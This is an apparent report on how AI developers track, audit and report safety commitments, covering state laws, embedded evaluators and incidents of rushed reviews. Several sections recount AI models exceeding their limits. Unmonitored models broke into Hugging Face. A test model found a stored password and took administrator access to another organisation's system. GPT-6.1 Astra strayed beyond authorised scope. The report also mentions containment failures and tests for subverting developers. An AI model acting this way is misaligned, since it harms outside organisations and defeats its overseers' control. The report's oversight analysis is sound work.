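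OpenAI promises to keep a record of the reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group, as well as the group's decisions and reasoning. It also tracks suspected violations of the framework.

In records like these, exceptions need the most detail because people tend to forget why they allowed them. OpenAI does not run Astra's misalignment monitor on Chat Completions, one of its older developer interfaces. OpenAI's reason is that the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. This is sensible for now, but if a product team later adds this ability, the exception should end. The record should therefore name the exception's owner, its expiry date, and the change that would end it.

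It should also state the assumption behind the exception. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account in Constantin's article. Writing down what it assumed about the model's abilities would have given someone a reason to check that assumption as new test results came in.

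Directors need a shorter version of all this. OpenAI's framework does not specify which reports the board's Safety and Security Committee routinely receives. The most useful items would be the risks executives have accepted, the exceptions still in force, the conditions past their deadlines, and the cases in which leadership overruled the advisory group. Executives may be reluctant to volunteer those cases, so it is better to agree in advance that every board report will include the number of them, even when it is zero.

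## How are commitments tracked and reported to regulators and outside evaluators?

A promise in a safety framework stays in force until the company changes the text, and may apply to a dozen models by then, whereas a condition attached to a launch ends once somebody meets it. Companies record their framework promises in a commitments tracker. None of the three companies has published its tracker, so the entry below is a reconstruction.

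### From a sentence to an entry

Each entry in a commitment tracker needs the obligation, the event that triggers it, an owner, a due date, the evidence that would prove completion, and any exception the framework allows, but frameworks rarely specify all six.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it added on 28 May 2026 to meet legal requirements, contains a typical example. In it, OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether the Model Reports for its "most capable" models need an update. The Model Report documents the risk assessment and safeguards for a model. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, the entry might look like this:

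| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Obligation | Decide whether Astra's Model Report needs an update |
| Trigger | Six months have passed |
| Owner | Not named; perhaps the legal team, with the head of preparedness |
| Due date | 3 March 2027, if the period starts at release |
| Evidence | A dated decision with reasons, and the new report if there is one |
| Exception | No update needed if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer |

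The commitment only requires OpenAI to make a decision every six months, so the company could comply for years by deciding each time to change nothing. The tracker should therefore record the reasons for each decision as well as the date.

The due date is uncertain because OpenAI does not say when the six months begin. If they began when OpenAI published the framework, the first decision was due on 28 November 2026, more than three months earlier. It is also unclear whether an update during the period restarts it.

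OpenAI doesn't say which models are its "most capable" either. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so someone has to decide whether the older Astra still counts as one. The duty might end for a model once a better one appears, even if many customers still use it.

The exception for a planned release is the easiest to misuse because plans change. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, then held it back. Anyone who had skipped an update to an older model's report because of that plan would have lost their justification within weeks. A well-written entry would set the exception to expire on the planned release date, so that someone has to review it.

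A program manager cannot settle these questions alone, but can ask the lawyers for one reading, record who chose it, and work to the earliest possible date until they answer. This is much easier in the first month than in the sixth, when a team that has missed the earliest date has a reason to prefer a later one.

Some sentences in a safety framework are too vague to be useful entries in a commitment tracker. Google's framework allows for outside experts "as needed", a phrase that the paper *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises. The phrase sets no trigger or date, so nobody could mark the entry overdue.

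### What the law adds

Until January 2026, a company that broke its own framework mainly risked embarrassment. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since then, now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

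Several of the law's deadlines can be entered in a tracker. A large developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report. The developer must also review its framework every year. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

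The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months by default, but the developer may choose another "reasonable schedule" if it informs the office in writing. The tracker should therefore include a copy of that notice, because it may contain the actual due date.

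In the European Union, the relevant commitments are in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign use it to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code calls for a first report on a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

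New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in the summer of 2026. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three state laws very similar in scope and substance, except that only Illinois requires audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a "de facto national compliance standard". The remaining differences still matter for those who must meet the deadlines.

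| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit of compliance | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

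If a company discovers a reportable incident at noon on Wednesday, 1 March 2028, its report is due by 16 March in California and by noon on Saturday, 4 March in Illinois. The two periods can also start at different times, because California counts from the discovery of the incident and Illinois counts from when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The company therefore needs to record both times in its incident log and have somebody on duty at the weekend. If lives are in imminent danger, both states allow only 24 hours.

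Deciding whether an incident is reportable may be harder than meeting the deadline. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in California's law involve actual harm, such as an injury caused by a model that escaped control. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's systems but injured nobody, the incident would probably have to fit the fourth definition to be reportable. A tracker limited to incidents the law requires companies to report would miss many events a safety team would want to study.

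The law also prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company publicly claims that it completed every required assessment, its evidence is the tracker. If someone marked an entry "complete" without checking, the company could make a false public statement.

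California's whistleblower rules protect some of the people most likely to notice such a mistake. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which could well include a program manager for the policy. A large developer must give these employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers or violations, send the person monthly updates on its response, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that legislators had removed contractors from these protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

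For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's $1 million penalty is 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. A rational company might treat California's penalty alone as a minor expense, but a lawsuit can also force the company to produce internal records, and states can sue under laws other than SB 53. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face, it alleged public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

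### Independent audits from 2028

The Illinois audits would test the tracker most directly. The unsigned version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the signed law kept the annual audits, their start date and the penalties.

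Under the earlier text, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may forbid copying and require the auditor to read on site.

The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for compliance have enough power to do the job. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

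An auditor might choose 20 entries marked "complete" and ask for the evidence behind each. A calendar invitation for a review meeting would not be enough for the entry on Astra's Model Report, because it would not show that anyone made a decision. If the company begins collecting evidence only in late 2027, the people who made earlier decisions may have left or forgotten their reasons.

The auditor checks whether a company complies with its framework but does not have to judge whether the framework is good. A company that makes a few vague promises would pass more easily than one that makes many precise promises. This gives companies a reason to write less into their frameworks, and the annual audit could strengthen that incentive.

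### Mapping one company's practice to the law

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the legally required framework in California and the public summary of the company's safety and security framework in the EU. The EU code's Model Report is called a "transparency report" in California. A program manager who keeps these equivalents in one place can collect the evidence for an assessment once and use it for both regulators.

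OpenAI also divides responsibility between its American operating company, which answers for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, which does so for the EU code. Several executives and the Safety Advisory Group may propose changes to the document, and the legal team runs the process. OpenAI presents material changes to the board's safety committee and the Irish directors, and publishes them within 30 days, the same deadline as in California's law.

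OpenAI assesses at least once a year whether the document is still adequate. It also promises to write and carry out a plan to fix the problem if it finds that it has not followed the EU code. That plan would need its own entry in the tracker, with an owner and a date. Otherwise, the company could count writing the plan as fixing the problem.

Some of the mapping is simple. OpenAI's top two tiers for cyberattacks have nearly the same definitions as the High and Critical levels in its Preparedness Framework, so one set of tests can serve both documents. But although OpenAI lists harmful manipulation as a risk, it calls its approach "exploratory" and has no settled tiers for it. A checklist could therefore mark every required risk as covered while the method for one of them is still missing.

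Anthropic published its counterpart, the *Frontier Compliance Framework*, in December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect. It covers cyberattacks, the risk that a model sabotages work or escapes control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains separate and voluntary. A member of GovAI's team argued in the review of Google's framework that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI needed a second document, and tentatively welcomed Google's decision to keep a single one.

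The separation may affect which promises are legally enforceable. California can penalise a large developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has designated the newer document as that framework. But OpenAI's instruction to halt development at the Critical level is in the Preparedness Framework, and the newer document has no equally explicit rule. Breaching that instruction might therefore not violate this part of the law, although a misleading public statement about it still could. No court has decided the question. Meanwhile, the tracker should have a column showing which document each promise comes from and who can enforce it.

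### Promises outside the frameworks

Companies also make commitments that appear in neither kind of framework. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for strong internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it, but the public could still see a company break it.

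OpenAI has already linked some of its work to the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's claim that its agreements with outside evaluators support its commitment to independent assessments of its safety controls. Those agreements may not fulfil the commitment, and an announcement alone is not enough to mark it complete in the tracker.

OpenAI also made 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it changed its corporate structure, according to the *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over the restructuring. The group considers the most important concession to be the requirement that directors consider only the company's mission when making decisions about safety and security. Compliance with this requirement is hard to track because the evidence is a director's reasoning, which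 meeting minutes may not capture.

An executive can also create a commitment with a single public post, and OpenAI's chief executive did so in September.

### The terms for embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outside organisations that work inside a company to check its models and safety practices. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit them and give them access similar to an employee's. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

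By the middle of October, Anthropic had settled terms with METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they can publicly challenge. The third tier, which METR has, adds employee-level access.

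OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their terms differ so much that the word "embedded" reveals little by itself.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six people with desks, company hardware and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No approval needed. Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
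| SecureBio, at Anthropic | A review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | Anthropic must approve |
| Accenture's AI business Faculty, at Anthropic | Tests of models and safeguards. Anthropic was still working out the details in September | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
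| METR, at OpenAI | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and monitoring data from one large reinforcement learning run | Unclear |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and their results | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training runs | Some findings, but OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

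Reports conflict on how much access Anthropic gives outside evaluators. At the end of November, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that METR, SecureBio and Accenture all had "employee-like access". In October, Reuters had reported such access only for METR and placed SecureBio in the first tier. Anthropic may have widened its agreements with SecureBio and Accenture in between, or the later article may have simplified them.

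OpenAI's outside evaluators differ as much in their methods as in their access. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR may choose its own priorities, but only within the one training run. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring but have not yet settled its scope. Transluce examines the quality of OpenAI's tests and may return for about eight weeks in early 2027 to examine how the results influence releases.

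### Has OpenAI kept its pledge?

Several AI safety researchers worry that OpenAI's new safety program won't be enough. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the outside evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo, one of the evaluators, may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved. If another employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

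This rule could discourage the most important conversations, because an employee who has seen a skipped check may not want the company to know that they talked to an outsider. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless it confirms the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can still report the refusal.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its evaluators may ask to speak with employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, wrote that the evaluators were getting "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Some limits on access are reasonable, since a leak of model weights or training methods could create a risk.

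Those reasons explain why evaluators have narrower access than an employee. In October, METR proposed that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) finds that the November terms fall far short of this standard. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support this finding. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed.

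Zvi reaches the same conclusion, though he welcomes the four projects as a first step. He also quotes three safety researchers who saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI had recently dismissed all three, and they are in a dispute with the company, but they also know how it treats outsiders. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after the public promise.

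The fairest status for Altman's pledge in a tracker would be "partly met", with the missing access listed and a date set for the next review. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, so it could still meet the pledge in full, and the entry should stay open until it does.

None of the four projects mainly checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which is a more basic gap. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic has said embedded evaluators should verify that a company "is keeping its safety commitments". METR may publish its findings about Anthropic's safety practices and incidents as well as its models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. For checking commitments, this wider assignment may matter more than the extra computer access.

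Independence is a problem at both companies because each chooses its own evaluators. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it receives access to models and free use of them. Accenture has closer commercial ties, since it and Anthropic expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding this kind of evaluation. If Anthropic also wanted Accenture to do its audit in Illinois, lawyers would have to decide whether the partnership counts as a financial interest.

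Good access is also of limited use without enough time. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had more material than they could read. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as much worse than that of human researchers. A program manager can help by preparing the records before the evaluators arrive and logging every request, refusal and redaction. The log would show whether the evaluators received the agreed access.

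### When a company rewrites a promise

A company can also end a commitment by changing it, as Anthropic did when version 3.0 of its policy dropped the promise to pause.

Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one has less influence over the technology's development. Anthropic's chief executive again called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that safe development is possible, and added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

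Chris Painter of METR objected when the change became public, telling *TIME* that without fixed thresholds that could halt development, danger might rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Another objection is that a promise to pause matters most when pausing would put a company at a disadvantage. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. If a company withdraws such a promise once competition becomes intense, outsiders have less reason to rely on its other promises.

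Anthropic's argument is stronger against a rigid promise to pause whatever other developers do than against making any firm commitment at all. The company could have promised to pause under narrower conditions, for example only if its main competitors made the same promise, or for a fixed number of weeks. Amodei now supports laws that would slow all frontier developers together, which would address the problem of pausing alone. He has also delayed some of Anthropic's own models, so the company can still pause without a pledge, but outsiders can no longer know in advance when it will.

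New commitments can be weak from the start. Johnson reports that Anthropic will "experiment with" a two-week delay before it uses frontier models to train future ones. A single trial would satisfy that wording. A tracker entry would have to specify which models the experiment covers, when it ends, and who decides whether to make the delay permanent.

Rewriting or withdrawing commitments can make a company's record look better than it is. Suppose a company made 20 commitments, kept 16 and withdrew the four it was about to miss. If staff delete the withdrawn entries, the tracker shows 16 of 16 commitments kept, or 100%. If they leave the entries in and mark them "withdrawn", it shows 16 of 20, or 80%. Each withdrawn entry should include the original wording, the reason for the change and the name of whoever approved it.

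California's 30-day rule requires a company to publicly justify material changes to its legal framework. The rule probably does not apply when Anthropic changes only its voluntary policy, so the most ambitious promises may be the easiest to change. Anthropic does publish a changelog for that policy.

### Scoring kept promises

In 2023, AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government, on subjects such as security and outside testing. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how far 16 companies had kept these commitments by applying a detailed scoring guide to their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little above 50%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

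The method measures what companies disclose as much as what they do. A company that protected its weights well would score zero if it published nothing about it, and a company might earn points by describing protections it did not really have. The low score for security may partly reflect secrecy, which is sometimes sensible. The high scores do not prove compliance, since the researchers could not inspect the companies' internal records.

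The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies' current practices in six areas. Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led in five areas, while OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek and Mistral. The grades do not measure how many commitments a company has kept, so a company could weaken a commitment and still rank first if its practices remained better than its competitors'.

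Neither project checks the promises in the current frameworks one by one against internal evidence. The audits in Illinois could do some of this checking from 2028, because the auditors will have to describe material deviations. How much the public learns will depend partly on what the companies redact.

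## What happened when reviews were rushed, skipped or held up a launch?

Outsiders have learned about missed or shortened reviews mainly from employees, journalists and watchdog groups, and occasionally from the companies themselves. The known cases are therefore a skewed sample that leaves out reviews someone skipped without a colleague noticing and launches a company quietly delayed by a week.

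### GPT-4 in India

The earliest well-documented case predates the frameworks. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new OpenAI models for major risks before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of Bing with an early form of GPT-4 in India before the board had approved it.

This became public in June 2024, when former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described it to Kevin Roose for the New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. It then confirmed that small tests had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but approved them later.

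OpenAI's independent directors had not known about the test either. *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (Keach Hagey, The Wall Street Journal, 2025) reports that an employee stopped one of them in a hallway to mention it, after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had brought it up. It also reports that Altman had told the directors that the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork and found an approval for only one of the three.

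A shared record of approvals would have settled the question about the three changes in minutes. A test like the one in India is harder to prevent, because Microsoft had the model and could start a test without asking OpenAI. A record can prevent this only if access depends on it, for example if engineers cannot switch a model on for any customer until the system holds a signed approval. The rule also has to count a small experiment as a release. Otherwise a product team may sincerely believe that a trial with a few users is part of preparing for the review.

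### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI's beta framework, in place by the spring of 2024, required tests for dangerous capabilities and allowed a release only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower. GPT-4o, launched on 13 May, was an early trial of these rules. Two months later, Pranshu Verma, Nitasha Tiku and Cat Zakrzewski reported in The Washington Post that the safety team had compressed its tests into a single week to meet a date set by the company's leaders, and that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. One employee told the newspaper that "we basically failed at the process."

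OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of its preparedness team said a week had been enough for the tests, but conceded that this was not the best way to do them and said the company was rethinking its approach.

In September 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's safety staff had worked 20-hour days and lacked time to double-check their results, and that a later analysis found GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's August system card rates GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion, which the framework allowed, so the published score does not show that OpenAI released a model its rules prohibited. The more serious problem is that if the score had been higher, OpenAI might not have found out until after the launch.

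The review was planned around the launch date, when the date should have depended on the review's outcome. A program manager could have worked backwards from the date and told executives weeks earlier when the checkpoint had to arrive for the tests to finish in time. They could also have asked for the date to be described as provisional wherever it appeared, including on the party invitation. Neither measure would have helped if the executives had kept the date despite the warning.

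### Anthropic's late evaluation

Anthropic reported its own lapses in October 2024, when it announced version 2.0 of its policy. It had finished one evaluation three days late. It had also found its rules unclear on how and where to note changes to "placeholder" evaluations, provisional tests it had listed before it had better ones. Some of its tests may also have missed basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts.

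Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal because it had used the extra three days to improve the tests, the replacement tests were more accurate than the placeholders, and its models were still well below the thresholds. These reasons are plausible, but Anthropic was assessing its own conduct. A weak method for drawing out a model's abilities also undermines the claim that the models were well below the thresholds, because that claim depends on the test scores.

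A calendar entry with an assigned owner would have caught the late evaluation, and a change log would have fixed the confusion about placeholders. Spotting the missing techniques required someone who understood the tests, or at least a checklist written by such a person.

This is the only early case that a company disclosed without outside pressure. The company could do so because someone had compared the policy with what staff had done.

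### From months to days

In April 2025, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, by Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times, reported that staff and outside groups had only days to assess OpenAI's most powerful models, down from several months. Criddle's eight sources included people who had tested GPT-4. Testers had six months for that model, and one of them told her that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some testers of o3, which OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week.

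The evaluation group METR added some support a few days later. It wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple tools around the model, so o3 might be more capable than the results suggested.

OpenAI defended its faster schedule by citing its automated tests, but it did not explain how testing on that schedule would find the sort of ability that took testers two months to notice in GPT-4. Some of Criddle's sources also objected that OpenAI had tested earlier checkpoints than the ones it released. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were basically identical to the final models.

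No published rule set a minimum testing time, so OpenAI did not break one by shortening its testing. A company could set a minimum by having its evaluators state, before each launch, the shortest testing period after which they would vouch for a negative result. Anyone who then allowed less time would have to overrule the evaluators on the record.

### Safety documents that came late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days. Google had signed the 2023 White House commitments, under which companies publish a report with each significant public release. On 3 April, TechCrunch pointed out that the model card was missing. Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch.

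This depends on what "release" means. An experimental label is useful if it limits who can use a model. Anyone with an account could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the label did little to reduce the risk the report was supposed to describe. In August 2025, TIME reported that 60 British legislators had accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments over the same model. Google said it was keeping them.

A late model card is often the easiest failure to prevent, since the writers can draft most of it while the tests are running. Somebody has to decide early that any public access counts as a launch, and require the card before access opens. If the product team can open access without it, work on the card will compete with work on the next launch.

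In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework and promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that xAI had missed the 10 May deadline. xAI published its framework on 20 August, 102 days late. It gave no public explanation at the time, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company forgot the date, could not agree on the text or did not consider the promise important. A tracker would have prevented xAI from forgetting the date and would have exposed either of the other two problems.

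### Two disputes about wording

Anthropic promised in September 2023 to define the protections called ASL-4 by the time it had a model that needed ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. The same day, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic's policy still did not publicly define ASL-4.

An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise was more specific because it also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was approaching the threshold. The main version history did not mention that the promise had been removed, but a marked-up copy linked from the same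 page did.

Anthropic followed the rules in force in May 2025. The complaint is that a reader who relied on the 2023 promise had no easy way to learn that it had ended. If Anthropic had kept a public list of its promises, including withdrawn ones, there would have been little to expose. Such a list would not have settled whether Anthropic was right to drop the promise.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex had higher stakes because California's SB 53 had made some frameworks legally binding a month earlier. OpenAI released the coding model on 5 February 2026 and, as a precaution, treated it as its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment before a model at that level is used internally on a large scale. Fortune reported on 10 February that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without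 these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to pursue a goal by itself for a long time, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. It had no definitive test for this autonomy, but judged from indirect tests that the model lacked it.

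OpenAI may well have intended the narrower meaning when it wrote the framework. But it explained that meaning publicly only when the broader one would have been inconvenient, and readers have no earlier record to check it against. Under the broader reading, a launch requires a whole set of safeguards, while under the narrower one it requires a test for autonomy good enough to justify leaving them out. A program manager who turned that sentence into a checklist in 2025 would have had to ask which reading applied. OpenAI could then have corrected the text months before it had a model for which the answer mattered.

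### A model held back for four months

Anthropic finished a powerful model called Mythos early in 2026 but did not offer it to the public. In April it gave access to a group of partners so that defenders could secure important software before attackers had similar tools. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco (Fortune, 2026). *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei later said the company had held the model back for four months. The technology blog Tech Trenches dates the delay from February to June and quotes Amodei's estimate that it probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

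This is one of the longest holds that any of the companies has described. The main reason was the risk of cyberattacks, for which Anthropic's current policy has no threshold, so the policy cannot fully explain the hold. Executives acted on a danger that the policy did not list, which speaks well of their judgment, but different executives could have released the model without breaking the part of the policy that sets thresholds.

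An unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches. Limiting access to partners creates extra work because each one needs accounts, rules on who may use them and somebody to check the logs. A weakness at any partner can give outsiders access to the model.

### OpenAI's pauses after the July incident

Hugging Face detected the July intrusion into its systems about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI's monitoring should have caught the intrusion, but it was not running because the company had underestimated the model.

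OpenAI restricted work on Astra on 7 August. It announced on 18 August that it had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment and was keeping its largest frontier run on hold, as Constantin reported. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. After the containment failure on 20 September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for another 11 days.

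Executives chose what to stop and when to resume; the framework did not set these dates. Version 2 calls for a halt to development at the Critical level, but in August OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra had reached that level. The Hugging Face incident was a containment failure, for which the framework has no specific timetable.

Some of the coordination evidently worked. OpenAI could separate the jobs that met its new controls from those that did not, which requires a reasonably accurate list of which jobs are running and where.

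Fortune (2026) reported on these pauses, and on similar ones at Anthropic, in early September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and that companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls. The halt in late September somewhat supports his point, since a pause in August had not prevented another containment failure.

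### Test environments that were open to the internet

Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, describes four models that reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that an error during tests with an outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, despite instructions to disable web access. The sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours. In one, an early version of a model kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system.

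Anthropic notified the affected parties and found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight. It then suspended some of its cybersecurity evaluations before release and paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments. This was a sensible precaution, but the suspended evaluations also produce evidence that a launch review needs.

KTVU lists similar intrusions by other companies' models, including one by Meta's Muse in August and three by Google's Gemini in May. Meta attributed the Muse intrusion to a misconfiguration during tests by the security firm Irregular. Google disclosed the Gemini intrusions only in September, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal.

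A simple check could have prevented the open connection at Anthropic more easily than any other failure in this section. Somebody had written the correct instruction, but apparently nobody confirmed that the partner had followed it. Before a test begins, an engineer can try to reach an outside address from within the environment and attach the result to the test record. This takes a few minutes, and the program manager can refuse to mark the test as ready without it. An alarm on outgoing traffic would also have helped, since the session ran for 10 hours.

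### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope users had authorised. KTVU reported that OpenAI researchers had raised the concerns, and that the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

In this case the review worked as intended. The tests found a problem, the researchers' concerns reached people who could act on them, and those people gave up a planned release date. The reports do not mention a capability threshold, so this decision too looks more like a judgment about the model's behaviour than the automatic result of a rule. The timing may have helped, because the company had just halted training over a containment failure and would have found it hard to justify releasing a model known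 to exceed its permissions. The same finding might have met more resistance in a calmer month.

### Anthropic's announcement in November

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced two measures, one concerning a model that does not exist yet and the other concerning models Anthropic has already built. Headlines often merged the two.

Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the safety and security standards it requires before pre-training. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Smaller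 research projects continue during the delay, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

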